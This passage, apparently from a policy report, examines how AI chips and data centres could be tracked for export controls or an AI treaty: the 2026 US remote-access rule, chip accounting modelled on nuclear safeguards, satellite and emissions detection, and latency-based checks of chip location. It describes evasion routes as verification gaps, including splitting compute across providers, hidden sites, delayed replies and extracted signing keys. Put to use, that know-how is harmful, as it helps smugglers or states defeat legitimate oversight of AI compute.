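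The customer checks that followed were weaker. In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that training AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The customer checks in the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China must also keep barred parties from using the chips remotely through rented computing, according to the text in the Federal Register.

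### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best US chips could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

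The rule applies to data centres outside the United States that serve companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Anyone who ships advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence if they know it provides or will provide these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, would exceed the limit.

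Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 500 H100s at a data centre in Japan. An Indian developer rents another 300 there and uses them to train a model for the same Chinese company. The rule covers indirect access, so both rentals count. Together they come to about 12.7 million TPP, and the next supplier to ship advanced chips there needs a licence if it knows about the rentals. The same would apply if the 800 chips were split between two sites that shared their work over a network, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

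This limit applies to computing capacity, whereas the European and Californian thresholds apply to total computation. At 40% utilisation, a customer just below 12 million TPP would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule is strict by the standards of AI law, but a customer willing to wait that long could train a large model without exceeding the limit. The rule also counts only one data centre or one linked group at a time, so a customer can stay below the limit by splitting its work between unconnected providers.

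A data centre must identify its customers and find out whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. The chip seller must obtain evidence of those checks that it can show to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. US law thus already has a counterpart to Baker and colleagues' advice about refusals, although here the consequences fall on the seller when the data centre withholds information.

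If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the limit with chips it already has, its owner or operator must also get a licence, even if they played no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have required checks on foreign customers at those sites.

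Nobody has to send BIS a regular list of a data centre's customers. The records stay with the data centre and the seller until someone applies for a licence or BIS asks to see them.

The rule does create a monthly report, but as a condition of a licence exemption. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS thinks these countries carry a higher risk of diversion. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the report must give the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The firm's list does not include serial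 numbers. Without them, BIS could use the reports to count the chips sent to American companies in Malaysia, but not to identify one of those chips if it were found in Shenzhen.

Another report covers data centres that supply compute only for recommending products or content, as online shops and social networks do. The licence requirement does not apply to these data centres if the exporter submits the report online. Greenberg Traurig points out that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software, even if it also makes recommendations.

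A data centre that was already serving covered companies above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, if it wants to continue. The public can comment on the interim rule until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule and backs legislation to give the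 rule a firm legal basis.

BIS also now says that a 2023 control always covered chips exported for a Chinese company that used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing capacity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke the control under this new interpretation to report themselves. This could discourage honest reporting, because a data centre that accurately describes its past customers may be admitting to an offence it did not know existed.

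### Which duties cover compute

| Duty | What triggers it | What the authority receives | Covers chips or sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model; training details on request | No |
| California; New York from January 2027 | A model above 10^26 operations | Mainly safety plans and incident reports | No |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | A model above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 a second | Training activities; each cluster's location and power | Yes |
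| January 2024 cloud proposal (never finalised) | A foreign customer who could train a large model | The customer and the planned training | Customers only |
| Remote-access licence | Over 12 million TPP for covered companies | A licence application | Yes, outside the US |
| Monthly export report | A licence-free shipment to a US-owned recipient in five countries | Parties, products and quantities | Chips shipped |

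Of these, only the revoked order required ongoing reports of where large clusters were. Malaysia may soon require something similar. Its trade minister said in late 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Nvidia is also compiling its own chip records. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The news agency IANS reports that the requirement applies to non-US "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI computing, and that the results are for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia says it will also visit customers' sites after delivery. An auditor could compare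 these records with what a data centre has declared, though Nvidia supplies the tool and also profits from selling the chips.

### Balancing the books on chips

Chip accounting compares the number of chips that should be in a country or company with the number that inspectors or electronic checks can find:

*unexplained gap = chips shipped − documented failures and returns − chips counted*

Suppose a hypothetical country has received 500,000 AI chips. Inspectors count 488,000, and owners have documents for another 7,000 that failed or were returned to the manufacturer. The remaining 5,000 are unexplained.

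Some gap is normal even if everyone is honest. Chips may be in transit on the day of the count, a technician may throw away a dead one without recording it, and inspectors may have estimated the total from a sample of sites. The verifier has to estimate the standard error, which is how far such errors typically move the result. If the count, the shipping records and the failure records have independent standard errors of 1,800, 800 and 350 chips, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2,000 chips.

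The gap of 5,000 is therefore 2.5 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and average zero, honest records would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time. The chance of smuggling also depends on how common smuggling is, so this result doesn't mean the chance is 99.4%.

If the verifier accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, it raises an alert when the measured gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 3,290 chips. If someone has diverted exactly 3,290 chips, the usual errors will put the measured gap below this threshold half the time, so the verifier will miss half of such diversions.

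| Chips really diverted | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% (a false alarm) |
| 758 | 10% |
| 3,290 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 80% |
| 6,580 | 95% |

If the 3,290 chips were H100s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 88 days at 40% utilisation. The 758 in the table is the number of H100s that exceeds the remote-access limit. Diverting that many would raise an alert only twice as often as diverting none, so national totals are almost useless for enforcing a limit that low.

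The verifier is more likely to detect repeated smuggling if it carries unexplained gaps forward from one quarter to the next. Suppose a smuggler removes 1,000 chips every quarter. A verifier that accepts each quarter's gap as a new starting point has about a 13% chance of noticing the loss each time. If it instead compares all the chips ever shipped with all the chips it can now find, the missing chips add up while the standard error stays roughly the same, so the chance of an alert rises to 64% after a year and 97% after seven quarters.

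A standard error accounts for random variation but not for mistakes that consistently push the count in one direction. If a clerk entered seventy 72-chip racks twice, that alone would create a gap of 5,040 chips. A declaration also has to define what it is counting, since a 72-chip rack could be counted as one unit or as 72.

Serial numbers help more than better statistics would. With a serial number for every chip shipped and every chip found, the verifier can list the 5,000 chips and their last known owners instead of knowing only the total. The verifier would spot the duplicated racks immediately and, if most of the remaining chips had gone to the same two resellers, would know whom to visit first.

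### How the nuclear inspectors do it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used this sort of accounting for decades to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States divide their nuclear plants into zones and report what enters and leaves each one. The plant periodically takes stock. The IAEA adds the material received to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with the amount counted. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for". States report changes monthly and must also send a special report if they think they have lost an unusual amount.

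The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which someone could make a first nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. AI has no agreed equivalent. MIRI's draft treaty starts at 16 H100s, the remote-access rule at about 758 and the 2023 order at roughly 100,000. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can say whether a standard error of 2,000 chips is small enough.

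At plants that handle plutonium in bulk, the IAEA has the same problem as the verifier in the invented country. A large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel might process 8,000 kilograms a year. The IAEA's working figure for the standard error at such plants is about 1%, which makes the annual balance uncertain by about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A 5% false-alarm rate would put the alarm threshold at about 130 kilograms. Accounting alone cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at such a plant, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking, and judges the results alongside what it knows about the state as a whole.

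Ordinary power reactors are easier to check than plants that handle dissolved plutonium. Their fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, and the count should match the records exactly. AI chips can also be counted individually, but a reactor core holds a few hundred assemblies that rarely move, while a large country has hundreds of thousands of chips that break, change hands and travel in ordinary lorries.

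Both systems also depend on an honest first declaration of stock. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and the mix of isotopes indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. Chips carry no such physical record of their past, so a verifier who doubted a state's first declaration would have to rely mainly on makers' and resellers' sales records.

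## Finding and measuring data centres from outside

If a state leaves a data centre out of its declaration, the verifier may still find it through satellite images, sales of electricity and equipment, or people who work there. The same evidence gives a rough check on the size of a declared site. So far it has worked much better for measuring known sites than for finding new ones.

### Photographs and heat from orbit

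Most outside monitoring relies on optical satellite images, ordinary photographs taken from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what an analyst looks for. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look the same, but it has lorries and loading bays along its sides. Rows of box-shaped backup generators and a substation stand near the hall. In the United States, the substation is usually an open concrete yard full of transformers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide from a non-profit that tracks AI computing, adds that in China a rectangular building often covers the substation, though cables still come out of it.

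The cooling equipment reveals the most about a data centre from outside. Cooling towers have large round fans on top, while air-cooled chillers have grids of much smaller ones. Most of these features are visible in images with pixels 50 centimetres across, but the small fans are visible only with pixels under 30 centimetres.

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can use the images for free. Their pixels are 10 metres across, which is enough to show a newly cleared field. Sharper commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Free services such as Google Earth also have sharp images, but users cannot choose the dates, and older images are easier to get than new ones. Cloud can hide the ground in any optical image.

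Thermal images could help to show whether a finished building is running. The public Landsat satellites take thermal images with pixels 100 metres across, but a data centre for 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square metres, a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 metres, so the same roof would fill about 160 of them. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations shows when a site goes live, but SatVu owns the satellite and sells this service to investors. The Federation's study treats thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

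### Two sites in the Federation's study

The study followed one data centre through its construction. In October 2024, the builder Khazna announced a 100-megawatt AI site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The analyst assembled eight free images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. The first, taken five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supported Khazna's claim that it had broken ground.

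On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, images from late May and June still show an early stage of building, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna's timetable had also been optimistic. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. It later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images better. Someone cheating on a treaty would understate their progress instead of exaggerating it, but the same images would have shown that a site was larger or further along than its owner had declared.

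The second site was Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds 200,000 AI chips. In an image from 19 October 2025, the analyst identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, generators and two kinds of cooling equipment. The local utility had said that one of the substations would supply 150 megawatts. A newer one looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it would supply another 150. The utility's announcements gave 142 megawatts for the first and 150 for the second. The estimate was a good match, but it depended on a published figure for a similar substation next door, which a verifier may not have in a secretive country.

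The gas turbines at Colossus are the study's best example of a discrepancy found using images taken from outside. Local permits covered 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a hired aeroplane showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and the October satellite image showed 12. But the people who hired the aeroplane already knew where Colossus was, and nobody stopped them from flying over it.

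The images could not show how many chips were in either building, what type they were or what they were being used for. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had raised this objection to satellite monitoring in 2024. According to the study, images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. During construction, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go. Images reveal less after a site opens, when cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. The study also describes optical images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even the largest halls may look too generic.

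### Estimating a site's power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database that combines satellite images with permits to estimate each site's computing capacity, power use and construction schedule. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power use by identifying the type of cooling equipment, counting the units and multiplying by a typical capacity. If a hypothetical site has 60 chillers that each remove 2 megawatts of heat, they can cool a load of about 120 megawatts. If each removes only 1.5 megawatts, the estimate drops to 90 megawatts, and it drops further if some of the chillers are spares.

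According to the Federation of American Scientists, this method gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus. The published figure of 300 megawatts is within that range, but the range would also fit a site two-thirds larger. Images do not show how fast the fans are turning, so the method estimates how much power a site could use rather than how much it is using. Some Amazon data centres also have no obvious cooling equipment.

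Epoch's database is also far from complete. *How to Catch a GPU* calculates that its sites hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch concentrated on sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so a more thorough search would probably find more.

AI data centres tend to draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. An electricity company can measure this load directly, and may record it every 15 or 30 minutes for a large customer. To see these records, a foreign verifier would need the company's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues note, a spy. They cite a less detailed precedent, in which economists compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

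Grid records will not show a site that generates its own power, but its exhaust might reveal it. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied Colossus 2, a newer and larger data centre in Memphis that runs on a gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the contiguous United States every hour, in blocks of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. Single readings were too noisy, so they rotated each one to match the wind direction, averaged two weeks of readings and subtracted the pollution already present before the turbines arrived.

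A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour (standard error 220). After February 2026, the average was 870 kilograms an hour (standard error 165), about 19 times what the permit implied for the 41 permanent turbines it covered. Those turbines were to have equipment that removes most of the pollution, but the company was still running temporary turbines, and by late July only 14 of the 69 had such equipment.

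This result is impressive for community groups and regulators, but the method has a serious limitation for a verifier looking for hidden sites. Gauld and colleagues say that emissions at the expected rate would have been undetectable, so the method would have missed the plant if its turbines had been clean. The team also knew where to look and had readings from before the plant opened. Where no satellite takes hourly readings, a verifier would have to use satellites that pass over about once a day.

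### From power to chips

Suppose a verifier has concluded that a site has 100 megawatts of power. To estimate the number of chips, it divides by the power each chip needs, including a share of the power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling:

*number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip, overhead included*

At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the answer is 100,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 71,000 chips. Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers.

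| Power per chip | Chips at 100 MW | Basis of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 100,000 | *How to Catch a GPU*: 10 MW for 10,000 H100s |
| 1.2 kW | 83,000 | Scher and Thiergart: 6 MW for 5,000 H100s |
| 1.3 kW | 77,000 | Colossus 2: nearly 1,000 MW for about 770,000 chips |
| 1.4 kW | 71,000 | The example above |
| 1.5 kW | 67,000 | Colossus: 300 MW for 200,000 chips |
| 2.0 kW | 50,000 | A hypothetical chip that needs more power |

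The table treats the 100 megawatts as exact, but the power estimate can be the larger source of error. A verifier who had only Epoch's range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus would estimate between 143,000 and 357,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

A count of chips is also an unreliable guide to computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, an operator that replaced all its chips with ones three years newer could do about four times as much computing with the same 100 megawatts, and the building might look unchanged from above.

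Total power also doesn't show what the chips are used for. If the 71,000 chips were H100s at 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days. They could instead spend those 41 days answering customers' questions and use about as much electricity. A fast meter on the supply cable might detect the regular pattern of power use during training, but a satellite image or a monthly bill will not.

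### Paper trails and informants

In open countries, public records often give more detail about a data centre than satellite images do. The state of Mississippi's records for the Colossus 2 power plant list each turbine's capacity, pollution controls and date of arrival. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's team searches building permits and other local legal documents as well as satellite images. The data centres it finds this way were already in public files, but few people had read them. However, a permit is out of date as soon as the builder departs from it, and a covert government project would not apply for one publicly.

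Customs data, which many countries publish monthly, may show chips or other equipment arriving, but it does not cover chips made domestically. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. They compare this with Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks arms buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

Banks could also report unusual purchases of AI hardware. In the early 2010s, one bank's report of suspicious payments exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks file these reports only when they notice something unusual, and a buyer may use a shell company to hide its identity.

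Informants can reveal things the other sources can't, including what the chips are used for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties, and it paid a total of $83 million to three people who reported Merrill Lynch. Money may be less persuasive to an engineer on a secret state project who faces prison for talking. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could prevent its staff from contacting the verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution.

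### What else looks like an AI data centre

Cryptocurrency mines are perhaps the most troublesome source of false alarms, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The average is 75 megawatts, and some have as much as 500.

Ordinary cloud data centres have the same kinds of halls, generators and cooling plant as AI ones. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. The share has probably fallen since, but an analyst who finds a data centre still cannot assume it contains AI chips.

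In a utility's records, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital or university campuses can also look like data centres. Many of these are easy to rule out with a photograph. A suspicious substation may also supply a different building nearby rather than the one next to it.

Analysts can also overestimate the number of chips at half-built sites, because a company may install power and cooling long before it receives any chips, or run out of money and never receive them. An analyst who converted Ajman's announced 100 megawatts into chips in November 2025 would have estimated 71,000 when the site had virtually none. A thermal image might help, but a cold roof could mean either that the site has no chips or that the operator has switched them off for the day.

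Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from everyday buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which stand out beside such a small building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

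### Would anyone find a hidden site?

The closest thing to a published detection rate comes from a computer classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is too small to be sure how poor the classifier is with small sites. If it normally found half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score for larger sites may not hold when someone is trying to hide them, and the classifier would be of little use if it also flagged thousands of factories.

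*How to Catch a GPU* gives a judgement rather than a probability for sites whose owners try to hide them. It considers a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but cannot confidently rule out a hidden site of that size or one with 10,000.

*Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic, estimating that the US and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest. The 98.5% figure is a share of chips, not the chance of finding a particular site, and it assumes that both governments cooperate. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000 chips. If those were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten days.

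A commenter in an online discussion of covert projects guessed that spies would have an over 70% chance of exposing one. The guess had no calculation behind it, and it assumed that the leading powers had already destroyed their own chip-making machines.

Baker and colleagues don't expect satellites to find every site, and list them only as a supplement to six main layers of verification. Two of those layers use devices attached to the chips, so they can't help a verifier who doesn't know where the chips are. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies are the layers best suited to finding unknown sites. A large project needs builders, engineers and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues concede that nobody knows how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The three layers may also fail together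 if a government is good at frightening its staff.

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. They expect a state could train a large model across 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each, perhaps at 30% extra cost. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres have room for that. Some states also have power sources that aren't connected to the public grid. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that can each generate tens of megawatts or more.

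Scher and Thiergart also give more practical reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. A search would lead inspectors to government buildings full of classified computers, most of them without AI chips. An agreement would regulate chips anyway, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, so a verifier could follow each chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor the construction of data centres.

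A verifier needs to know who bought the chips already sold. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to around a million, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very high, but a state would have to gather nearly all the missing chips to reach it.

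Plan A war-games a secret Chinese programme built beneath a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail. A dam seems a sensible choice because it could provide both electricity and cooling water without a new grid connection. The scenario's covert-project branch assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would draw about 700 megawatts, though newer chips would need less.

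The authors think a project of that size would very likely be found, but their argument doesn't depend on finding it. In the scenario, the world has around 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The covert project would have roughly 0.5% as much computing power as the open research, so it would progress slowly as long as few new algorithms leaked to it. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the authors remain substantially uncertain.

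The hidden 500,000 would be a much bigger problem under an absolute limit such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. At 40% utilisation, they could exceed its ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half. Plan A can still work if a site goes undetected, but the same miss would be a disaster for a treaty meant to stop such training altogether. Even under Plan A, much depends on keeping new algorithms away from the covert project. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader expected that the US and Chinese governments could probably build secret projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders had. If either also obtained an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, the reader saw little to stop it from secretly breaking the deal.

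A verifier's best chance of finding a large site may come before it opens. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a secret training site on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds the idea technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Once running, such a site might escape detection completely, but its builders would be much easier to catch during construction or maintenance if someone were using radar and optical satellites to watch cable-laying ships and the yards that build such structures. An underground site would be much easier to maintain and perhaps easier to detect after completion, but its builders could pass the work off as a mine.

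A state has an advantage if it finishes building before an agreement comes into force, when fewer people are looking. Archived satellite images reduce that advantage, because an analyst who later becomes suspicious can check them for spoil heaps, lorries and cranes from several years earlier. These images may justify a site visit, which is still the surest way to find out whether the building contains AI chips.

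## Checking where the chips are

A site visit shows which chips are in a building that day, but some could be moved the next. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of AI servers with papers giving Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. A verifier who had only the papers would have placed those servers in Southeast Asia. To find out where chips are, a verifier has to contact them over a network or send someone to look at them.

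### How a reply time limits the distance

GPS can't reliably verify where a chip is, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal is to time a message to and from the chip instead.

The verifier needs a trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signed number. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and records how long the exchange took. The number must be unpredictable, or someone could collect signed replies in advance and keep them next to the server.

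*maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, since cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip takes time to sign.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's registered address is in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. The nearest likely site for a large data centre in China is the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply within 19 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in China. For a server in Hanoi, only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, the same proof would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds.

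These figures assume that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio and laser signals travel faster through the air, at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. A cautious verifier would use that speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond round trip to 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area again, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

### What a late reply means

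Congestion, a damaged cable or an indirect route can delay a reply, but nothing on the network can make it arrive early. Network problems can therefore only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Suppose a cable fault diverts Johor's traffic and the chip's reply takes 45 milliseconds. The chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of Singapore, which includes both Johor and Shanghai. The verifier has no evidence that the chip moved, so it should log the result as "not confirmed". If the software recorded "moved" instead, one damaged cable could produce a false alarm for every chip in the region.

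Repeating the check removes most of the effect of congestion, because only the fastest reply counts. If congestion delayed nine replies out of ten at random, the chance of 50 late replies in a row would be about 0.5%. A detour lasting several days would delay all 50, so the verifier would have to wait or try a server on a different route.

Only a quick reply to a nearby server can prove that a chip is in the wrong place. If a chip registered in Johor, Malaysia, replies to a server in Hong Kong within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of Hong Kong and cannot be in Malaysia. The innocent explanations are mostly clerical, such as a lawful move missing from the register or wrong coordinates for the server.

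A smuggler can avoid this by keeping the chip offline or delaying its replies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes a proposed security device for AI chips, suggests using such delays to protect privacy. The device would slow its replies until they only just confirmed that it was in the permitted region.

Most smuggled chips will therefore show up as "not confirmed", along with legitimate chips that are in storage, switched off or on a network with no internet connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that location checks reveal little while chips are in shipping or warehouses. This is a particular weakness because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, Transformer reports, often through a company in a third country that imports them legally, relabels them, ships them on and then disappears.

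One remedy is for the verifier to open a case if a chip has not responded to a landmark within, say, 60 days of export. This deadline would catch a diverted shipment that never reaches its declared site, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a legitimate data centre opened late, as many do.

### Accuracy and the number of servers

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports round-trip times measured between a cloud server and 30 of 48 reference points around the world. Even the fastest reply showed only that the server was within 3,168 kilometres of a reference point, an area about the size of Africa. Together, the measurements were consistent with the server's true location and ruled out nine of eleven false ones.

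This is respectable for a test without a landmark near the chip, but it would be too imprecise for export controls in Southeast Asia, because a circle of that radius around Singapore includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

Accuracy depends mainly on how close the nearest server is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that typical checks will identify only the country, but that they will be much more precise if a trusted server is very near. According to El Español, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded that even under the best conditions, a check could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometres. A signal takes 0.2 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, which leaves almost no time for routers or signing. So a check might show that a chip has left Malaysia, but it could not distinguish between two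 data centres in the same city.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It gives the figure of less than $1 million as the cost of the firmware update, which may explain the difference. A demonstration with Nvidia H100s used servers rented from Google, so the verifier might not need to build its own network.

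Checking where chips are costs little compared with buying them. If $12.5 million a year covered a million chips, the check would cost $12.50 per chip per year, while an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025.

### The secret key

A location check measures the distance to whatever holds the key, so the verifier has to assume the key is still inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could sign replies in a permitted city while the chip ran elsewhere. The verifier would receive prompt, correctly signed replies and raise no alert.

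The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smuggling for large data centres, because the smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That is reasonable for smugglers who want to make money, but a government with its own chip laboratories might consider the effort worthwhile, and a treaty would have to account for that.

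In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Two chips of the same model differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfectly uniform, and software can measure some of the differences. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. If the method failed to recognise even one legitimate chip in 10,000, checking a million chips once would produce about 100 false alarms.

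### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had developed an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with its servers. Nvidia said it was working on a program for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the location tool could show which country the chips were in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

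The tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the last two get a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine. Hopper includes the H100, so a verifier would apparently have to trust the customer's server more when checking H100s. The demonstration with H100s suggests that Nvidia could fix this.

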